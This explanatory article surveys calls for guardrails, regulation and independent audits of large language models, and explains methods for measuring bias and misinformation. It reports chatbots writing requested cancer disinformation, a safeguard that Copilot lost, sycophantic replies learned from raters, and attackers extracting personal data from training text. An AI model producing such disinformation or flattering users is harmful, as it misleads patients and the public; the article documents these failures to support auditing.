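# Guardrails, regulation and regular audits for large language models: bias, misinformation and privacy

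## What do the calls for guardrails, regulation and audits ask for?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a text by training on very large amounts of text. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies also build them into search engines and medical note-taking tools. They can treat groups of people unequally, produce fluent falsehoods and reveal personal data. Since 2023, doctors, researchers, campaigners and US state attorneys general have asked for guardrails (measures that limit what a model takes in or gives out), binding rules for the companies involved, and regular audits by outsiders. People tend to make these requests together, but they differ and often respond to different harms.

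### How the harms get in

In pre-training, one stage of making a model, a company feeds it a huge body of text, much of it copied from the public internet, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov (2024), in *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, liken the result to a compression of the text into the weights. The weights take in prejudices, errors and personal details from the text along with its grammar. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 repeated the popular misconception that it can help. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, recount that researchers have also shown that an attacker can get a model to reveal names and social security numbers from its training text.

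Post-training shapes how the model answers. People write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. A second model learns to imitate their rankings, and the company uses its scores to push the first model towards answers that people prefer. This makes chatbots polite and teaches them to refuse some requests, but it also rewards whatever raters happen to like. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, state attorneys general describe how a model can come to exploit its raters' quirks with flattering or agreeable replies. Raters could pass on shared prejudices in the same way, and personal details in the sample conversations also become training data.

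Developers then build a product by adding standing instructions, filters and sometimes web search to the model. Treder and colleagues report an experiment in which an instruction to imitate a particular person raised the number of toxic replies from ChatGPT up to sixfold, so instructions added at this stage can undo some of the behavior instilled by post-training. They also report that Microsoft's Bing wrongly confirmed that Google's chatbot Bard had shut down, based on a user's joke. The privacy risk is different at this stage because users type in details about themselves and the system may correctly infer sensitive facts that they never gave.

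Bias causes two kinds of harm that call for different tests. Representational harm is a stereotype or insult in the model's text. Allocational harm occurs when an employer or clinic relies on the model and a group gets fewer interviews or worse care as a result.

### Who has asked for what

People were calling for audits before ChatGPT became famous. Mökander and colleagues cite the researchers who coined the term "foundation model" (a model adaptable to many tasks) and wanted such models to be rigorously tested and audited. They also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

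Medicine produced some of the most specific demands. In *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*, Meskó and Topol (2023) note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 521 medical devices that use AI by April 2023, 392 of them in radiology. The FDA sorts devices by risk and intended use, but a language model has no single intended use, and its answers change with the conversation. Meskó and Topol therefore asked regulators to create a new category for these models, guidance for companies and hospitals that add them to existing services, and rules broad enough to cover sound and video in the future. They also wanted a way to distinguish medically trained models from general ones, and they wanted regulators to oversee the company developing a model rather than each version of it. They rejected the moratorium on stronger models that Elon Musk and others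 had proposed in March 2023, because it would be unworkable unless governments intervened, and they considered such intervention bad policy.

Meskó and Topol hold that regulators need to act only when a developer claims a medical use for a model or someone adapts a model to one. This plan would not cover a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain.

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary chatbots in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, published in the medical journal *The BMJ*. In September 2023 they asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Three of the five wrote 113 posts in response to 120 requests. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused every time. Twelve weeks later Claude 2 still refused, but Copilot wrote the posts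 without any trickery. The researchers had reported their findings to the developers of the three compliant chatbots, and none confirmed receipt. They could find neither a public register of reported faults nor a description of the intended guardrails on any developer's website.

They concluded by calling for "enhanced regulation, transparency, and routine auditing". Their data best support the call for routine auditing, because a single audit in September would have passed Copilot. An editorial in the same journal, summarised by BMJ Group (2024), added that someone must enforce the safety standards as well as write them. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that in November 2025 ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation,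 while Copilot complied with 14 of 30 direct requests. It describes such safeguards as "minimally audited" and calls for systematic, long-term monitoring.

Both studies concern disinformation, where a user sets out to spread falsehoods. Meskó and Topol worry more about misinformation, where the model gives a false answer that nobody asked for. A guardrail that refuses malicious requests does not protect a patient who asks in good faith and gets a wrong dose.

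Treder and colleagues, reviewing uses of language models in dementia care, go furthest on who should do the auditing. They reject self-auditing because companies have a reason not to look hard for problems that would hurt them. They want independent auditors who are strictly regulated or who work under an international body such as the United Nations. The auditors should keep their tests secret, since companies can train their models on public ones. Each risk would get a score, and the scores might be combined into one. Combining them seems a weak idea, because a hospital worried about leaks and an employer worried about discrimination need different numbers. When the team surveyed people with dementia and their supporters, most welcomed the technology, but they raised concerns about bias, data privacy and transparency.

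In December 2025, a group of 42 state attorneys general, who have the power to sue, wrote to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and nine other companies after a series of deaths and hospitalisations involving chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). They objected to "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs, and defined "delusional" as false or likely to mislead, which covers almost any factual error. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *40 state ags warn against delusional llm outputs* (2025), lists their demands: safety tests, recall procedures with a record of success, permanent on-screen warnings, named executives accountable for the problem, and independent third-party audits. Storyboard18 reported that the auditors could be academics or civil society groups and should be able to examine systems before release.

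Fewer campaigners have defended voluntary action since. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies gave outside researchers access but could withdraw it at any time where no law secured it. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), asks for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies. Hedfeld (2026), in *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, gives an economic reason for preferring law: a firm that spends money on openness or fairness bears a cost its rivals can avoid, so its promises will not last unless rules, possibly including audit requirements, change the financial incentives.

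In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and expects a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The attorneys general and Americans for Responsible Innovation put deaths and mental illness first, whereas bias and patient data were prominent in the medical calls of 2023 and 2024. The focus of a law that responds to the most prominent calls may therefore depend on the year it is written.

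### What counts as an audit

In practice, one of these demands can be met without the others. Claude 2 had a working guardrail against cancer disinformation in 2023, in an industry that Menz and colleagues call self-regulating. Copilot had one and lost it, and outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had meant to remove it. A regulator has to take the company's word if the law requires guardrails but no outside check. Belli complains that auditors without legal backing need the company's permission.

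A company can train a guardrail into the model or put it around the model, as a filter on questions or answers. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4 in September 2023, yet only Copilot refused, so Menz and colleagues infer that Copilot had extra safeguards outside the model. Claude 2 refused through two different websites, which suggests that its safeguards were in the model itself. A rule on guardrails therefore has to specify whether it applies to the provider, which develops the model, or the deployer, which puts it to use.

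"Audit" is the loosest of these terms. An evaluation is any test of how a model behaves, whoever runs it. When a company evaluates its own model and publishes the results, it produces a test report, which may be accurate, but the company chose the tests and decided what to publish. An audit requires somebody independent, who compares the model, product or company with a stated standard and reports a finding. Menz and colleagues were independent and published what they found, but they had no standard for how many refusals make a pass, so their study was an evaluation. Certification goes beyond an audit because a recognised body vouches that a product meets a predefined standard, under arrangements that keep its judgement honest.

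Mökander and colleagues define audits a little more broadly. They accept both the compliance audit, which checks against a fixed standard, and the risk audit, in which an independent examiner asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Standards for language models had yet to emerge in 2023, which gave them a practical reason to include risk audits.

### Three layers of audit, in a hospital

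Meskó and Topol, as well as Menz and colleagues, cite Mökander and colleagues on how to audit a language model. Mökander and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the provider's governance, the model and each application, and pass the results between these layers. They divide the audit this way because the provider cannot foresee every use of its model, and the deployer seldom knows how the provider built it.

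A hospital could license a general model, connect it to the hospital's own leaflets, and offer patients a chatbot that suggests how soon to come in, based on their symptoms. According to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, numerous hospitals in China have already built the Chinese model DeepSeek into clinical work, although it produced nearly all the medical disinformation that testers requested when they attacked its safeguards.

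In a governance audit, auditors examine the provider as an organisation. They review how it manages quality and risk, create a dated record of design choices, training data and tests, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to documents, staff and training data. In the hospital's case, they might discover that the provider had collected posts from patient forums without removing names, or that nobody there reads fault reports from customers, but they would not learn what the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain.

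A model audit takes place before release. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four properties: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile input, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. Auditors need access to the model's parameters and training data. One available test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions from 38 subject areas and gives a percentage score. Auditors at this layer could catch the coughing myth, or a model that recites people's details. But a good score on general questions does not guarantee true answers in a specialised field, let alone about this hospital's rules on fasting before surgery. Auditors can also find skewed training data, but they would miss most discrimination because what counts as unjust treatment depends on the setting and the jurisdiction.

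An application audit examines the chatbot itself. Auditors check whether its purpose is lawful and within the uses the provider allows. If the provider forbids diagnosis and the chatbot in effect diagnoses, the hospital has a problem however well the model performs. The auditors then study the effect on patients, before launch and continuously afterwards. They could submit pairs of complaints that differ only in the patient's name or age, compare the urgency of the advice, read the logs and interview users. Black-box access, which lets them send questions and read answers, is often enough. They would find that the chatbot tells older women to wait, or quotes a withdrawn leaflet. They might not find out why, and they could easily miss memorised personal data that no question drew out.

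The layers help only if information moves between them. The hospital should send its logs to the provider, and the governance auditors should check that the provider acts on them. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for every provider and use application audits more selectively, making those for medical devices part of existing approval procedures. They judged governance audits too difficult to carry out for the many organisations that build on models. An application auditor would therefore check that the hospital has a plan for monitoring its chatbot, but nobody would examine the hospital's management as closely as the provider's.

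### The authors' doubts

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that much of this might fail. Their main worry about model audits is construct validity, or whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. "Truthfulness" and "fairness" are contested ideas, some definitions of fairness exclude one another, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. They still prefer rough, practical definitions to waiting for philosophical agreement, and point out that courts settle questions of truth every day using such definitions.

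Audits cannot address some harms. If translators lose their work to a model that translates well, the model has not malfunctioned, and the remedy is political. Deliberate misuse is hard to prevent because an attacker needs to find only one gap that the defender has missed. Auditing also depends on how the industry is structured. Governance audits make sense while few organisations can build large models, and model audits become harder to standardise if each user has a personal version.

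The largest gap is who should do the audits. Mökander and colleagues leave open whether auditors should be private firms, a government agency, an industry body, charities or an international organisation, and concede that no procedure is stronger than the institution behind it. They warn that without such institutions, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may make harm worse. They also want auditors to work closely with the companies, which have much of the expertise and all of the access. This is hard to reconcile with the secret tests that Treder and colleagues propose, because an auditor who helps a company improve its model must show it where the model failed, and then needs new questions for the next audit.

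## How can an audit measure bias?

An auditor needs to know which harm to look for before choosing a test. A model can make unequal decisions, portray people by stereotype, or serve some groups worse by giving them more wrong answers, even if it turns nobody away.

A paired test suits decisions. The auditor submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership and compares the outcomes. To measure quality of service, the auditor asks questions with known answers and compares error rates between groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites one such test, FairMedQA, which has 4,806 pairs of questions made from 801 patient descriptions. The accuracy of twelve models on it differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. To study portrayal, the auditor has to let the model write at length and then examine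 who appears in which role and in what words. Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes take less work but are a poor substitute.

### A paired test, step by step

Economists first used paired tests on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with typically White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar experiment on fourteen language models.

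The researchers took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They presented applicants one at a time because showing the two names together might have revealed the purpose of the test. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

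A pair shows no difference if both applicants get a yes or both get a no. This happened in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs tested with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so White-named applicants had a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher.

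If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide roughly evenly, with about 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. Writing b and c for the two counts, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and a value above 10.8 about one time in a thousand, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance. However, the four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, because an advertisement that elicits a biased answer once may do so again. Gao and colleagues therefore randomly resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results lay between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

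Human recruiters show a gap of about this size. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from a field experiment at 108 large American companies, after adjustment for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points from the same experiment.

None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later favoured White names. After a correction for fourteen tests, seven of them favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and six showed no clear gap. The gender test used 48,048 pairs and thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other twelve, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal, and they consider a preference in either direction unfair. But only one of their models dates from 2023, so the study is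 better evidence about the newer models than about a change between generations.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Employers and regulators often measure bias with the impact ratio, which is also the measure used in New York City's bias-audit law. It is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

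Suppose a model passes 60% of White applicants and 57.9% of Black applicants. With 24,000 applicants in each group, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the impact ratio is 57.9/60, or 0.965, so the model easily passes the rule. It would fail only if the rate for Black applicants fell below 48%. Yet out of every 500,000 Black applicants, the model would reject 10,500 more than if it passed them at the same rate as White applicants.

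The rule allows a much smaller gap when few people succeed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap was about 3.2 points, only a little wider than in this example, but callbacks were so rare that White names drew 50% more of them. That made the ratio about 0.67, which clearly fails the rule. An auditor should therefore report the two rates and the gap along with the ratio.

The paired test and the ratio can also disagree because a paired test compares invented applicants who are otherwise identical, whereas the ratio usually describes real applicants, who differ in other ways. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women hold a certain licence, and a model selects exactly the people who hold it. Swapping the names changes nothing, so a paired test finds no bias, but the impact ratio is 0.67. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the job requires the licence. US law has a theory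 for each situation, as the National Law Review explains. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others, which can be unlawful even without intent. Paired tests bear mainly on treatment, while statistics on outcomes can support either kind of claim. Calculating the ratio also requires data on applicants' race or sex, which the law may limit.

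The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces this law, planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers would lose a familiar yardstick but still face claims, since liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

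### A different signal can give a different verdict

Gao and colleagues signalled race only through names. People also reveal their background through their dialect, their past conversations or an explicit statement. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared these signals in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer had broken the law. They chose questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender, so any difference between groups counted as bias.

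Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine combinations to check. In eight of them for race, and also in eight for gender, at least one signal showed an advantage for one group while another showed an advantage for the other, and the margins of error did not overlap. An auditor using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about which group had the advantage in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority is only a reference point, since several signals could be misleading in the same way. But these figures are high enough that an audit based on names alone should not claim to have measured racial bias in general.

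One reason for the inconsistency is that models often fail to identify a user's group from the cues in a test. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified a Black user 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. It did so less than 2% of the time from past conversations. A paired test can therefore find no gap either because the model treats groups equally or because it failed to identify them.

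Signals of identity can also carry other information. African American English, for example, changes the grammar of a question as well as hinting at who wrote it. OLMo-2, one of the smaller models, never guessed that users writing in this dialect were Black, yet its responses differed by dialect more than those of any other model tested. A Black patient who writes in African American English could therefore get different advice from one who writes in standard English, even if the model has made no guess about race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting the result for each, since an average would hide the differences between them.

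### Pain treatment and pay

Two audits from November 2026 use more than one signal and reach different conclusions about different decisions.

Young and Matthews studied pain, which doctors cannot measure objectively and which they undertreat in Black and Hispanic patients in the United States. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, varying features such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models rated pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids in 6 cases drafted by the researchers and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, signalled by a label or a name, and the researchers compared the models' responses to each version with their responses to the White man.

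None of the audit's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for making so many. Six differences were significant under a looser correction applied separately within each configuration, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less reassuring because nine of the 238 differences in how often a model offered the drug could have been larger than 10 percentage points, and several models offered it to nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap to appear.

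The audit also shows how easily a test can miss bias. In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those answers could not have shown bias, so Young and Matthews removed the score. They also measured a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again. One model changed its pain rating in 35% of repeats. Across the study, changing the patient's identity altered answers barely more often than repeating the question did. Without this baseline, an auditor could mistake ordinary inconsistency for discrimination.

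The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The White male patient received the high dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. A hospital's chatbot could therefore pass a bias audit by treating all groups alike and still prescribe badly for everyone.

Keita and colleagues found that five language models gave men higher average salary estimates than women with the same qualifications. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The models, all fairly old or small apart from one large DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all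 ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In dollars, the gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year.

Besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had given male versions words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. They separated the two influences in a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models. The male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one model in the senior expert's role. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The headline result therefore measures how models respond to the whole presentation,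 and not all of it is a penalty for being a woman. The findings on race are weaker, partly because models recognised the intended group in only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones.

The pay gap favours men, while most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested preferred to interview women. These results need not conflict. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 several questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women and generally rated them as better qualified, but most offered women less pay. An audit would have shown a bias against men if it covered only interview decisions, and usually a bias against women if it covered only salaries.

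### From one-word answers to a working product

Auditors like one-word answers at temperature zero because they are easy to score and repeat, but these answers leave out how probable the model considered each option. Before answering, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 95% for one applicant and 55% for an otherwise identical applicant. Both get a yes, and the test records no difference. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the test records opposite decisions. The method can therefore hide a large difference when both probabilities are on the same side of 50%, and exaggerate a tiny one when they are on opposite sides. Auditors would learn more by repeating each question at the temperature the product uses.

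A real hiring tool may rank applicants against one another, read a long description of the company, or reason before deciding. Gao and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's newer models, while Young and Matthews tested several models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often on the clinician's cases, but the differences between patients mostly changed little. Young and Matthews also cite a preregistered study in which the choice between rating and ranking applicants affected results about as much as the applicants' identity did.

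An audit's result can depend even more on the context of the test. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details to the hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. Tonneau and colleagues note a further limitation of their own results for GPT-5.2. They tested the model through a programming interface, so their results don't reflect any instructions and filters that OpenAI adds for ordinary users.

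Despite these objections, an employer can use a short test to screen out a model like GPT-3.5-turbo before spending money on more elaborate tests. But passing is only weak evidence about the finished tool, which an auditor should test with its actual instructions, its usual settings and the kind of decision it will make. Cost is a weak reason to skip this step, at least for commercial models with simple inputs. Young and Matthews spent less than $15 on the responses they bought from commercial services.

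### Why benchmark scores are a weak substitute

AI companies often report bias using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored automatically. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which has 58,492 questions in eleven categories, according to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. If the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. In other versions, the text contains the answer, and the benchmark tests whether the model gives that answer even when it contradicts the stereotype.

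A high score on the bias benchmark BBQ requires careful reading as well as a lack of prejudice, and recent work suggests that reading may matter more. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

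The scores can also change substantially with the format of the questions. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models BBQ questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model stated its answer before or after its reasons. Typically, the format explained more than half of the variation in a model's bias score. On a scale from −1 to 1, GLM 4.7 Flash's score on sexual orientation moved from −0.145, a noticeable bias against the stereotype, to +0.005, almost no bias. Some models moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A company free to choose the format could therefore get a better score without changing its model.

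Even a stable score might not predict what a model writes or decides. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared BBQ results with bias in passages that models wrote themselves, and found no positive relationship in English or Korean. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested decisions more directly, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash put the chance that a person had attended a prestigious school or university 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. Its decisions about matched applicants for jobs, university places and legal aid hardly differed by surname. Across eight models, those with stronger associations did not reliably make more unequal decisions, but the correlation of 0.2 is too imprecise with so few models to rule out a real link.

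Abdullah X did not use BBQ, and none of these studies compared benchmark scores with decisions in a deployed product. Their results agree, though, and an earlier comparison of hundreds of trained models, which Abdullah X cites, also found no reliable link between bias inside a model and bias in its applications. An auditor interested in decisions would do better with a benchmark made of decisions. DiscrimEval, for example, combines 70 yes-or-no decisions with people of different ages, genders and races, for 9,450 prompts in each version. It still has the usual limits of short answers.

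### Is equal treatment always fair?

A paired test treats any consistent difference as a fault. That is reasonable if group membership should not affect the answer, as in hiring, but in medicine it sometimes should. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, and a chatbot that gave her the same advice it would give a man would pass a paired test while serving her badly.

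*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on identical treatment, and that a fair model recognises when a difference between groups is relevant, including when past discrimination justifies a remedy. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) illustrates the idea with two questions about whether to raise the representation of certain groups in an occupation. According to the paper, a model should treat all groups alike when the question is about sewing machine operators, but support efforts on behalf of particular groups when it is about university and college teachers.

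*Fairness through Difference Awareness* itself warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination, and can make differences look natural and fixed. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the White medical students and trainee doctors accepted myths about how Black and White bodies differ. Those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. In 2023, commercial language models repeated debunked ideas of the same kind. Encouraging a model to take race into account could make such errors more common.

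Current models often avoid favouring either candidate when a question presents two side by side. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) examined 1,437 answers on hiring and housing in which models refused to favour either candidate despite instructions to pick one. In 89% of these answers the model gave both candidates the same outcome, and 46% mentioned demographics or discrimination. An auditor who asks questions in this form may learn only that the model has recognised a question about fairness. There is also no reliable score yet for difference awareness. When Tang and colleagues varied the format of a benchmark for it, the format typically explained about 90% of the variation in the main score, a larger share than for BBQ.

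The two examples in this dispute need different treatment because clinicians can answer the factual question of whether pregnancy matters to a diagnosis, while the decision to favour an under-represented group among teachers depends on political values and the law, which a test score can't settle. For hiring, equal treatment is the sensible default, and the auditor can use the impact ratio to check whether the employer's criteria exclude one group without good reason. For medical advice, an auditor could ask clinicians to mark, before any testing, the cases in which sex, age or ancestry should change the answer. The auditor would then use the paired test on the unmarked cases and compare each answer in the marked cases with what the clinicians had written for that patient.

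## How can an audit measure misinformation?

To measure misinformation, an auditor needs to know the right answers, and somebody has to decide what they are. A paired test for bias doesn't require this, because the auditor only compares two answers with each other. The auditor must also choose which faults to count. A chatbot can make a plain factual error, repeat a false claim already circulating, give an outdated answer, or write a falsehood because a user requested one. Published tests often count several of these faults together, even though a model can do well on one and badly on another.

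### Four faults and how to score them

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted three of the four faults separately. In June 2026 the researchers asked six models 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were questions a voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections.

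For the voters' questions, the researchers first wrote complete reference answers using state election websites and other official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in the tested models' answers, and seven analysts then graded those answers against the reference answers. In English, 6% of the models' answers contradicted the reference. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice put Election Day on November 4, a day late. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline.

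A further 6% of answers were outdated. Every model wrongly stated, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left the date off, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Outdated answers are worth counting separately because they have a different remedy, which is to give the model newer sources. Auditors also have to update their answer key as the facts change.

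The models affirmed the false claim in only 4 of the 300 English answers to the leading questions, according to a language model grader whose work analysts spot-checked. But they gave wrong or outdated answers to 12% of the voters' questions. An auditor who counted only repeated falsehoods would have rated these models almost perfect and missed the errors most likely to keep someone from voting.

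Requested disinformation is the easiest fault to score because the request specifies the falsehood. The auditor only has to count how many requests the model fulfils, as Menz and colleagues did with cancer myths. A refusal is the right response to a request for a fake health article but a failure when a voter asks for the registration deadline, so auditors who use both kinds of prompt in a test should report refusals separately for each.

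### NewsGuard's recurring audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested the leading chatbots since July 2024, monthly at first and quarterly by 2026. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. Staff choose ten false claims that are spreading online, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs, and write three prompts about each, so each chatbot gives 30 answers. In the first prompt, an "innocent user" wants to know whether the claim is true. In the second, the user assumes it is true and asks for details. In the third, a "malign actor" wants help spreading it.

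Analysts grade each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A debunk refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A non-response neither refutes nor repeats the claim, as when a chatbot replies that it lacks the context to judge. An answer that repeats the claim is graded as misinformation, even if it also advises caution.

NewsGuard's own researchers decide what is true. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), the company's report for June 2025, describes how they checked a claim that flight-tracking data proved China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. They looked up the history of the flights and obtained a denial from the tracking website. The airline had also published a denial. Six of eleven chatbots had confirmed the claim, as had The Telegraph and News.com.au, an Australian site to which NewsGuard gives its top reliability score. A chatbot that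 relied only on highly rated outlets could therefore still have got this wrong.

The evidence in that case is good, but outsiders have reason to want an independent assessment. NewsGuard itself compiles the list of falsehoods, writes the prompts and grades the answers. It also cites its rivals' poor results to promote its own AI product, which draws on the same list. It does give researchers prompts on request so they can check for themselves.

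The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. The table also includes three other editions of the audit. Results for the first edition come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and another edition is NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes questions the chatbots did not answer.

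| Edition | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The near-doubling is partly due to the fall in non-responses. A chatbot that answers every question has more chances to be wrong, but also to be right, and debunks rose over the year from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard often also reports a "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false answers, because it holds that developers should not avoid a problem by having their chatbots decline to answer. By that measure the chatbots improved, with the fail rate dropping from 49% to 35%.

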